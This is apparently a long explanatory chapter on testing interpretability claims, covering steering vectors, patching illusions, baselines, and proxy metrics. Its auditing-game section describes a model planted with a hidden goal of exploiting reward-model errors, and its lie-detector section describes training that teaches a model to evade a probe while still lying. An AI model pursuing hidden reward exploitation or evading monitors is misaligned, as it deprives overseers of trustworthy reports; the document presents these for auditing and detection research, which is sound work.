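In another experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared a difference-of-means vector with the main direction of variation in the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the difference between their steering effects, measured by d, stayed below 0.27. The difference would also be small if neither vector changed the trait much, so the comparison should also report each vector's own effect. In a further test on different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.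 They attribute these larger differences to noisy classifiers, although d already divides by the spread of the scores.

Given the mathematical argument, successful steering alone still cannot establish that the model stores a concept along v. A tester can look for other reasons to prefer v. For example, if activations on ordinary prompts vary along v but hardly vary along v + n, v is the better candidate for a direction the model uses.

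### The dispute over location

Researchers had already run into a similar problem when they tried to find where models store facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used 652 facts known to the model GPT-J to test whether finding the layer that stores a fact helps in choosing which layer to edit.

To locate a fact, the researchers used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They separately used ROME, an editing method that changes one layer's weights to make the model give a false answer.

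At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13. The correlation was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, where it accounted for at most another 3.2% of the variance. They conclude that tracing shows where activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it. A successful edit therefore does not confirm a claim about where a fact is located.

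Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how this can happen. They studied patching along a single direction, which measures the difference between two runs along that direction and adds it to one of the runs. The patch can measure the difference in one part of the network and add it to another part that the network doesn't normally use.

They illustrate this with a network that takes a number x, stores it as (x, 0, x), and calculates

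output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x

The output ignores the first unit. The second could affect the output but is always 0 in normal runs, so only the third carries x to the output. If we patch the value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction midway between the first two units, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds without changing the third unit.

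Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They searched one MLP layer for a direction that carries the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the margin for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the layer's whole activation did not reduce it.

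The layer's output matrix ignores at least three-quarters of the dimensions in that activation. Removing the ignored part of the direction shrank the reduction in the margin from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream reduced the margin by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and by 127.5% after the same removal. The paper concluded that the first direction was an illusion and the second was a faithful representation.

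Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this test also rejects genuine directions. In the small network, patching along the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5. After removing the part of that direction that has no effect on the output, they calculated an output of only 1.8, so the third unit would count as an illusion under this test.

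The vector left after this calculation is shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, makes the output 5 again. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because a network with one output has only one direction that can affect that output. So we can't tell from the small network whether the test works. GPT-2's layer has hundreds of such directions, so the test can be informative there.

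Wu and colleagues also point out that patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they count as a null result. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the margin between the right and wrong answers, because several components often contribute to the same task, and three components that each shift the margin by half would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that a drop from 50.5% to 50.25% in the probability of the right answer halves the margin without changing the model's behaviour. Reporting both the change in margin and how often the answer changes avoids this problem.

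The two sides agree that patching along the MLP direction affects the output, but disagree about whether this shows something about the model's normal computation. A tester can check for the warning sign seen in the GPT-2 case, where patching one direction in a layer had an effect but patching the whole layer did not. This might happen because two parts of the layer normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think that is unlikely in as many layers as their results would require. They also suggest that ROME can work by activating an unused route through a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain Hase and colleagues' result.

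In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used a probe to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and steered them to make the model more truthful. Difference-of-means steering worked much better on these heads than on random sets of 16, where it often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

They then trained the edits to make truthful answers more likely, instead of using the difference of means. With trained edits, the same random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model. They also tested 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five worked equally well, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

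Wang and Veitch conclude that successful editing provides little or no evidence about location. Their method weakens this conclusion because the edit's strength could depend on the output of every head in the same layer, even though they restricted which heads the edit could change. A trained edit at an uninformative head could therefore still use information from the other heads. The experiment shows that edits at many locations can steer truthfulness, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses all of those locations equally.

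### A state that the model goes on to use

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task that can test the strongest of the four claims. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred. The rest is a hidden bit that also depends on their order, so the model can't work it out by counting moves. The experiment used two sets of rules, called Q8 and D8 after the mathematical groups they come from.

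After the model wrote the hidden bit, the layer 12 activation at that token was edited by adding the average difference between activations for the bit's two values, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace. The text still showed the original bit. If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to the edited state, and the rules determine exactly what it should write.

| Test | Q8 | D8 |
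|---|---|---|
| Next bit follows the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Same measure, editing random or perpendicular directions | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| How much more often the answer fits the actual move than a different one | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Answer follows the actual move when the inserted activation comes from a run that continued differently | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The score covers only cases where the original and edited states lead to different next bits. The control edits' score of 0.02 therefore means the model almost always continued from the original state.

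The last two tests in the table check whether the edit supplies a state or an answer. In one, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move, and the answer usually changed as the rules required. In the other, they copied in an activation from a real run with a different next bit. The model usually applied the move in its own prompt instead of repeating what happened in the other run.

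For comparison, the experiment also included the original model without fine-tuning and a model that learned from the same moves and final answers but never wrote the intermediate states. A probe could read the hidden bit at the edited token with 100% accuracy in all three models, which is unsurprising because the token itself spells out the bit. Only the model that had learned to write the states responded to the edit, while in the other two the next bit stayed at chance.

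The main result also held in Mistral-7B, where the next bit followed the edited state 93% of the time under Q8 and 94% under D8. When Qwen wrote the whole series of states itself, the figures were 66% and 90%. The Q8 figure was below the 70% threshold the researchers had set in advance. These figures cover only runs in which the model made no mistake before the edit (46% of runs under Q8 and 77% under D8).

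The steering result is strong evidence that the edited value works as a state in this task. But the task was unusually favourable, because the researchers had trained the model to write the state and knew the rule for updating it. Nobody has a comparable rule for refusal or honesty, so a tester would first have to work out what the model should do differently after the edit.

### Function vectors and the size of the push

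Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, a common type of steering vector built from the average output of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. Under the Q8 rules, steering with such a vector produced the intended next bit in 64.3% of new examples, compared with 80% for the register edit. Although these rates are fairly close, only 5.7% to 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the space of the register edit, so most of the push went in other directions.

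The researchers also tried two ordinary language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. A shuffled version paired the questions with the wrong answers, so "dog" might appear with "gato", the Spanish for "cat". Steering was supposed to restore the models' performance on these shuffled prompts.

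If the function vector recreates the state that the model naturally reaches on a correct prompt, then copying the activation from that prompt into the same place should work. A function vector scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the prompts should work too. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on 64 new prompts per model.

The reference edit copied the last token's activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. It made each model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts. The table shows how much each single-layer edit raised the margin, as a share of the increase from the reference edit. The last four rows use vectors of the same length as the function vector.

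| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural difference for that prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference from other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
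| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. The full-strength function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to natural size, the vector had almost no effect, and the model's own activation from the correct prompt recovered less than 2% of the reference effect.

In Llama, only the function vector for the right task had a clear positive effect, so the evidence supports the claim that the effect is specific to that vector. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the result shows that the right task's vector changes the answer, but not that the effect is specific to it. The two models were tested with different tasks, layers and strengths, so these results don't establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

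Some features of the test make the natural edits look especially weak. The reference includes the last layer, where copying the activation also copies the model's next-token prediction. The researchers built the function vectors from heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but inserted them at layers 7 and 8. At these earlier layers, the last token may not yet contain much information about the task. The vector could therefore resemble a state that the model normally reaches later, or one spread across several tokens, which Shih and colleagues also leave open.

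They tested whether the model quickly turns a steering vector into a lasting state of its own. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had already used it to create a separate state, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases they tested, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect until the subtraction came as late as layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. They found no sign that adding the vector early had created a state the model could maintain without it.

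### What a null result shows

An edit may leave the answer unchanged because the hypothesis is false. It may also have no effect because the tester chose the wrong layer, steered too weakly or missed part of the signal, or because the model compensated for the edit.

This kind of compensation is called self-repair. The backup attention heads described earlier are an example, since they can hide most of an ablated head's effect. A tester can prevent this by holding the later components at their values from the normal run, so that they can't respond to the ablation.

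Several null results in the experiments above would have been misleading on their own. The function vectors did almost nothing at natural size but had large effects at full strength. Editing random heads seemed to have no effect until Wang and Veitch trained the edits. Under the D8 rules, editing the register along only its leading direction failed and even pushed the model towards the wrong bit, but editing it along two directions worked. A tester who used only one steering vector might have concluded that the register had no effect on the next bit.

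A null result is stronger evidence against a hypothesis when the test was more likely to detect a real effect. In the example from the section on designing the experiment, the predicted shift appears 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. If the shift doesn't appear, the odds in favour of the hypothesis fall by a factor of 0.95 / 0.20, or about 4.8. If the tester is unsure which layer and steering strength to use, the test might detect a real effect only 30% of the time. The odds would then fall by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4.

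A positive control makes a null result more informative by showing that the same method can work in a similar case. Shih and colleagues' register edit had no effect in the two comparison models but worked at the same layer in the model that had learned to write the states. A faulty method therefore probably doesn't explain the null results, although the comparison models might have stored the hidden bit elsewhere.

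A null result should also include an upper bound on the effect size. For the activation copied from the correct prompt in Qwen, the 95% interval ran from 0.5% to 2.3% of the reference effect, so a large effect at that layer and position is very unlikely on prompts like these. Reporting only "no significant effect" would be much less informative, because a test too small to detect anything could produce the same result.

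### When a reliable handle is enough

A company that wants its model to refuse more harmful requests needs a steering vector that works reliably without unacceptable side effects. It may not care whether the model represents refusal along that vector. Non-identifiability doesn't undermine this use, because the company can use any of several equivalent vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limitation they describe "representational, not functional".

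Joshi and colleagues reply that a vector that works on the test prompts may fail on others. They cite studies in which edited facts reverted when the question was reworded and steering vectors were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. On the first prompt, v and v + n had the same effect, so the tester had no reason to prefer one. On the second prompt, v still worked but v + n had no effect.

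They propose stating which assumptions would make a result carry over to new prompts, and then checking them. For example, if every positive review in the training data is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, no method can separate sentiment from topic using those data alone. A tester who notices this can predict that the vector may fail on negative film reviews, and can collect examples that separate the two.

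Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of directions for a concept, whereas editing a particular fact requires separating the individual elements. A tester could therefore steer successfully without finding a unique refusal direction, which makes their position less demanding for control than it first appears.

They leave open whether such criteria can predict which prompts an edit will work on before anyone makes it. A team that wants control can get more direct evidence by testing the vector on the kinds of prompts it will be used on. Nobody can test it on jailbreaks that haven't been invented yet, so a well-supported account of what makes the model refuse would be more useful there.

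## Choosing a downstream task and a fair baseline

A steering result can pass every control and still be unimportant. In 2025 Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, described two worries about interpretability findings. An insight may be illusory, like the saliency maps that looked equally convincing on a network with random weights. It may also be true but useless, and Marks's invented example is a numerical glitch that makes GPT-2's vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times as long as it should be.

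Controls help with the first worry, but researchers usually invent a control only after a new kind of claim has misled them. Marks therefore also proposes testing an insight by using it to do something. An illusory insight should fail when somebody relies on it, and an unimportant one should give no advantage.

The task needs a goal that doesn't mention interpretability, such as "make this model more honest." A goal like "find the circuit for refusal" is unsuitable because only an interpretability method could achieve it, which leaves no baseline from outside interpretability to compare against.

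Marks sorts demonstrations into three levels according to the baselines they are compared against and the problem they solve. In a fair fight, every method works under the same restrictions, and the problem can be a toy one. If a new honesty method uses labelled examples of honest answers, the baselines include telling the model to be honest, putting some of those examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on them. A no-holds-barred comparison drops the restrictions, so researchers could collect better data for a baseline. A demonstration in the wild solves a real problem that people have. Marks asks only for fair fights at present, arguing that they provide most of the validation. However, whoever designs the task also chooses the restrictions, and can choose ones that happen to exclude the obvious solution.

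### SHIFT and the gendered words

Marks's own example is SHIFT, a method that *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested on a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. No method could use labelled examples that separated gender from profession.

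The researchers built classifiers on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and used sparse autoencoders to find the features that mattered to them. Ablating every feature in turn would take too long, so they estimated each effect from a gradient. If a feature has activation f, and the classifier's error changes by g per unit of f, then

effect of setting the feature to zero ≈ g × (0 − f)

With f = 3 and g = −0.2, the error increases by an estimated 0.6. To improve the estimate, they averaged the gradient over several points between f and zero.

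This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. A person read each feature's activating examples and promoted tokens, and judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession. Many of the irrelevant features concerned gender, such as those that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. SHIFT set all the irrelevant features to zero. In an optional last step, the researchers retrained the classifier's final layer on the original, confounded data.

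| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Ablating random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
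| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The gender columns show how often the prediction matched the person's gender, where 50% means no dependence. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The original Pythia classifier mostly detected gender, and SHIFT turned it into a good detector of profession. Ablating the same number of random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered. SHIFT with retraining also beat the concept bottleneck, a classifier whose only inputs are how closely a text matches each concept on a list. This was the only reasonable baseline the researchers could think of.

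Marks later learned of another baseline, which is to delete the gendered words from the biographies and then train an ordinary classifier. This is competitive with SHIFT and doesn't require a sparse autoencoder, gradients or a person to inspect 67 features.

Deleting words might not work on other problems of this type, but Marks points out that SHIFT might not either. Until somebody finds a task where word deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds, SHIFT may just be a more complicated way of deleting words. Such a task would need an unwanted cue that is spread through the text rather than confined to a few words. For example, the professors' biographies might all come from one website and the nurses' from another website with a different tone.

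The table is still correct, since the features did carry gender information that the classifier was using. But the discovery undermines the inference that SHIFT succeeded because it gave access to something deeper than the words in the text. SHIFT would also lose to a team that was free to collect biographies of female professors and male nurses, as the last row of the table shows.

Marks concludes that a method has to beat the best existing baseline, which its inventors may not know about. To find it, a tester can describe the task to someone with no stake in the method and ask how they would solve it. It also helps to consider crude fixes of each kind: editing the input text, changing the prompt, changing the training data, and filtering the output. Researchers who work mostly on activations may overlook fixes to the input, such as word deletion.

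### Prompting against steering

For steering, the obvious rival is to ask the model for what you want. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran this comparison on two layers in each of two Gemma models. For every layer they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and had a language model write 144 training texts per concept, half of them containing it. Each steered model then answered ordinary instructions while also bringing in the concept. A judge model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the three ratings combine as a harmonic mean:

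score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept scores 0.

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and the researchers placed this prompt before the instruction. The steering methods had an advantage because each could try 14 strengths per concept on five instructions and keep the best for the other five, whereas prompting had no strength to tune. The benchmark also tested how well each method detected the concept in a text.

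| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

LoRA fine-tunes a small addition to the weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. It was the only steering method to come close to fine-tuning, but on the larger model it was far behind prompting. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and nearly the worst for steering.

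The classifier in the last row, which only counts words, reached 0.914 on detection, so most of what the better methods achieved there required no access to the model. Wu and colleagues included this baseline because text written by a language model tends to contain telltale words.

It is less clear how much AxBench counts against sparse autoencoders. Its concepts came from automatic feature labels, which the benchmark's researchers consider shallow. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* chose features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the autoencoders' score on the larger model. At layer 31 they then beat every other method that edits activations, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best one's score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features by matching them to tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts. On several of the forums, these features steered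 about as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting, which the clearer labels had also improved.

Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow instructions. That training is a reason to use prompts when the goal is to control a model. But the objection has some force when testing whether a feature's label is correct, because a feature can have exactly the effect its label predicts and still perform worse than an instruction. A worse result than prompting is therefore good evidence about the feature's usefulness but weak evidence against the hypothesis.

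### Later scores

Prompting lost its lead. The table gives scores for layer 20 of each model, which Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) collected in *Steer Like the LLM*.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

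RePS comes from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which trained interventions on preferences between responses. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce the intervention from a written request. PSR is Heyman and Vandeputte's own method. They noticed that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They let the strength depend on the activation:

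h ← h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets v, w and b at each layer so that the steered activations match those of a prompted run. The method therefore beat prompting after learning to imitate it, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

On a different benchmark, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions such as writing a set number of sections, the best steering method beat prompting on two of four models. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 71.9% and prompting scored 85.7%, while combining a prompt with steering scored 93.1%. A tester should therefore decide beforehand whether the claim is that steering can replace a prompt or that it improves results when added to one.

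*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports a larger margin on Gemma-2-9B, 1.52 against 1.24 for prompting. These numbers don't belong in the table above, because their totals match a calculation that averages each rating over all answers before combining the three. Suppose one answer is rated 2, 2, 2 and another 0, 2, 2. Scoring each answer first gives 2 and 0, which average to 1. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2, 2, which combine to a score of 1.5. The paper scores both methods the same way, so the comparison between them can still be valid.

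MetaSteer also illustrates that a benchmark win may have little to do with an interpretability hypothesis. It adjusts the model's attention weights and assumes no fixed direction for any concept, so its success supports the claim that one can train a model to bring in requested concepts. PSR's success is a little more informative because it suggests that much of a prompt's effect is along one direction per layer, with a strength that varies by token.

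Prompting may be weakest when someone is trying to defeat it. In tests of suppressing a concept, RePS withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated instructions to avoid the concept. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, a later essay by Marks, argues that interpretability has a better chance on problems that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal. If a problem is easy to detect in behaviour, standard machine learning will usually handle it better, because developers can train directly against it.

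### Finding a goal that someone has hidden

Finding a model's hidden goal can serve as a proxy task. Nobody knows what hidden goals current models have, so researchers plant one in a model and test whether others can find it. They can then check the findings against a known answer, which they can't do for most claims about a model's internals.

Anthropic trained a model in this way and gave it to four teams who did not know the goal or how the training had worked. The goal concerned reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Reward models have exploitable errors, such as giving higher scores to answers that include some irrelevant detail. The researchers first taught the model about a set of these errors and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. Three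 teams found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, attacks through conversation, and analysis of the training data. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, did not find it.

Part of this apparent success for interpretability came from text search. The model had learned about the errors from written training material, and the successful teams could search it. A feature that responds to text about reward models is convenient for finding the relevant documents, but a keyword search might also find them. The fair baseline is therefore a team with the training data and a good search tool but no access to activations. Another useful comparison is a team with the activations but no training data, because someone auditing another company's model may have no data to search.

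Planting a goal through narrow fine-tuning can also leave strong traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text, so a tool may detect the recent training but miss a goal that developed gradually. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the reward-pleasing model so that other groups can try such comparisons.

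*Pando* is a more controlled version of the same idea. It fine-tuned 720 models to make decisions by small random rules over ten labelled fields, and the auditor has to work out each model's rule. Some models explain their decisions truthfully, some give no explanation and some give a false one. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model did at least as well as inspecting its internals. When they were missing or false, gradients that show which inputs affected the answer gave some advantage, and an automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements over those gradients.

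*Pando* concludes that a method that can't beat conversation with the model in this setting probably isn't ready for real audits. It also notes that each decision depended on fields at particular tokens, which suits gradient methods, and that the sparse autoencoders were not retrained for the fine-tuned models. A poor score for the autoencoders is therefore stronger evidence against using them off the shelf than against the technique itself.

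### An applied test on web agents

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a failure that occurs without anyone planting it. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose one that was not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not listed.

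A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Steering along a probe direction at a slightly later point corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. Out of 1,000 actions, about 326 would be invented without steering. Steering would correct about 277 of these and turn about 47 of the 674 valid actions into invented ones, so the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to 9.6%.

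The researchers then changed the prompt to present the available actions as a numbered list instead of JSON. The probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect, so the direction depended partly on the format. They also tried to locate the responsible components, but the best combination of attention heads and MLP layers corrected only 8.9% of the errors.

Aghzal and colleagues set out to explain the failure and say they succeeded only in part. As a downstream result, the 85% also needs a baseline that their main comparisons don't include. The software already has the list of valid actions, so a few lines of code can catch every invented action and prompt the model to choose again. A stricter version would let the model write only actions from the list, which would remove this error entirely. Steering would have to beat these fixes on something they can't guarantee, such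 as whether the agent finishes the task, since an action on the list can still be useless.

### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

"Chose an action from the list" is a proxy for doing the job, and it can stop tracking how well the job is done once somebody optimises for it. Similarly, a lie detector's results can stop tracking how often a model lies once developers train against them. Suppose a probe catches 90% of a model's lies and wrongly flags 5% of its honest answers. If the model tells 200 lies in 1,000 answers, the probe flags 180 lies and 40 honest answers, 220 in total. The developers then train the model to lower this count, and it falls to 60.

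The model may have become more honest. At the original error rates, 60 flags correspond to about 12 lies. Or the model may still tell 200 lies, with the probe now catching only 10% of them, which gives 20 correct flags and the same 40 false ones. Training rewarded the lower count either way, so the developers can't tell from the count which has happened.

They can find out by keeping a second measure that plays no part in training. For instance, they can ask factual questions in a neutral setting to establish what the model knows, then ask again in a setting where it has a reason to lie. An answer that changes is probably a lie. If L is the number of lies per 1,000 answers, the original probe should produce

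expected flags = 0.90 L + 0.05 (1,000 − L) = 50 + 0.85 L

Say that after one round of training, the second measure finds 100 lies and the probe flags 135 answers. The formula also predicts 135, so the probe is still working. After another round, the second measure finds 95 lies and the probe flags 60 answers, but the formula predicts about 131. The first round made the model more honest, and the second mostly taught it to evade the probe. The developers should go back to the model from the first round. If they had measured only at the end, they would have seen that something was wrong but not known which round caused it.

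A proxy can also drift from what it is meant to measure even if nobody trains the model on it, because researchers select methods by their scores. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) checked AxBench for this by counting only concepts where the steered answers reached a minimum rating for fluency and for following the instruction. Once the minimum rose past 1.2 out of 2, scores dropped sharply, and the methods with the strongest steering effects fell the most. Some of their advantage had come from answers that were less fluent or followed the instruction less well.

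This check can itself mislead. When the minimum was raised from 1.4 to 1.5, one weak method's measured improvement over no steering rose from 96% to 119%, but only because the stricter rule removed concepts that the method handled badly.

The judge model is also part of the proxy and needs checking. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that clearly addressed the requested topic but that the judge gave a zero for it. In their small trial, students tended to be more generous than the judge on some ratings, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method. To test for such a bias, people could rate a sample of answers from each method without knowing which method produced them.

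Interpretability researchers often use a task score as a proxy for understanding as well as for good behaviour. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that "the metric moved" can become the only progress anyone recognises, although a method can raise a score without teaching us anything about the model. One safeguard is to record a separate prediction about the model's internals along with the task score. In the web-agent case, the prediction might be that the direction represents "this action doesn't exist" and should therefore work in any format. That prediction failed even though the steering score looked good.

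### The test as a procedure

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) turn these considerations into criteria for judging interpretability work. They want researchers to ask what a finding enables someone to do, and they object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with each other. Suppose a company's assistant refuses 12% of harmless questions about medicines, and a researcher has a refusal direction that might help. The researcher could apply the criteria through the following steps.

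1. State the goal. The company wants to bring refusals of harmless medical questions below 4%, with no rise in answers to harmful ones. "Understand refusal better" would give nobody a way to tell whether the work had succeeded.
2. Name the action and who would take it. Here an engineer would subtract the direction, at a given layer and strength, whenever the assistant answers a medical question. Orgad and colleagues rate a proposal by how concrete it is, and "could inform safety research" comes at the bottom of their scale.
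3. Carry it out. The researcher applies the change and measures refusals on real questions from customers that played no part in building or tuning the vector.
4. Compare it with the standard alternatives. These include a sentence in the assistant's instructions and a small fine-tune on the same examples, with as much effort spent on tuning them. The test has to be large enough to separate the methods. If steering leaves 3% refusals and the prompt leaves 4%, a test with 500 questions for each has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points on the difference, so it can't say which is better. With 5,000 questions each, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, and the difference is probably real.
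5. Check that it generalises. The researcher rewords the questions, changes the format and language, and tries longer conversations. Ideally the finding also carries over to the company's next model without starting again from nothing.
6. Check that the effect is targeted. Refusals of harmful requests and performance on unrelated benchmarks should stay where they were. The chosen direction should also explain the behaviour better than other candidates, or the researcher has only found one of many ways to make the model refuse less.

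If the extra sentence in the instructions does equally well at step 4, the company should use it. The researcher's account of refusal may still be correct, but to show that it is useful, they would need a task where instructions fail, such as keeping the refusal rate steady when users try to talk the assistant out of its rules.

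## When to run the downstream test

Researchers with a new theory about a model's internals can pick a downstream task before they start and use the results to choose what to try next. They can also explore freely for a fixed time and then look for a task that uses their findings, or publish their analysis and leave the tasks to other people. If they pick the task first, they may abandon a good idea before its methods are ready. If they leave the tasks to others, they may work for years on a theory that turns out to be useless. Exploring for a fixed time limits both risks, provided the researchers get the length about right.

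### The record of sparse autoencoders

The main argument for testing early comes from sparse autoencoders, which researchers kept improving long before they knew whether the tool was useful. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation h as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each direction d belongs to one feature, and f measures how strongly that feature fires. Training rewards a small reconstruction error (the gap between h and the sum) and sparsity (few features firing on each token). Researchers used these two measures to compare designs because they could compute both without inspecting any features.

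A dictionary can score well on both reconstruction error and sparsity even if some of its features aren't the model's own concepts. Suppose a model stores "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1). Red squares, with activation (1, 1), make up 80% of the inputs. Another 10% are only red, and the remaining 10% are only square. A dictionary with the two true directions has no reconstruction error and uses 1.8 features per input on average. Adding a third direction for "red square" cuts the average to 1.0, still with no error. The sparsity score improves, but the dictionary now contains a concept that the model doesn't store separately.

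Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading the scores can be in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial data from known features so they could count how many an autoencoder found. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues describe working with these scores. Their team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to make any activation readable. Six months after the 2023 paper that got them interested, they had learned little about whether this was realistic. They had lowered the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low it had to be. They now think they would have made much faster progress by measuring results on tasks.

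Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, ran such a test in 2025. The task was to detect users' harmful intentions, including in prompts with jailbreaks. They expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to pick up the few relevant concepts. They therefore expected it to handle unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every coordinate of the activation.

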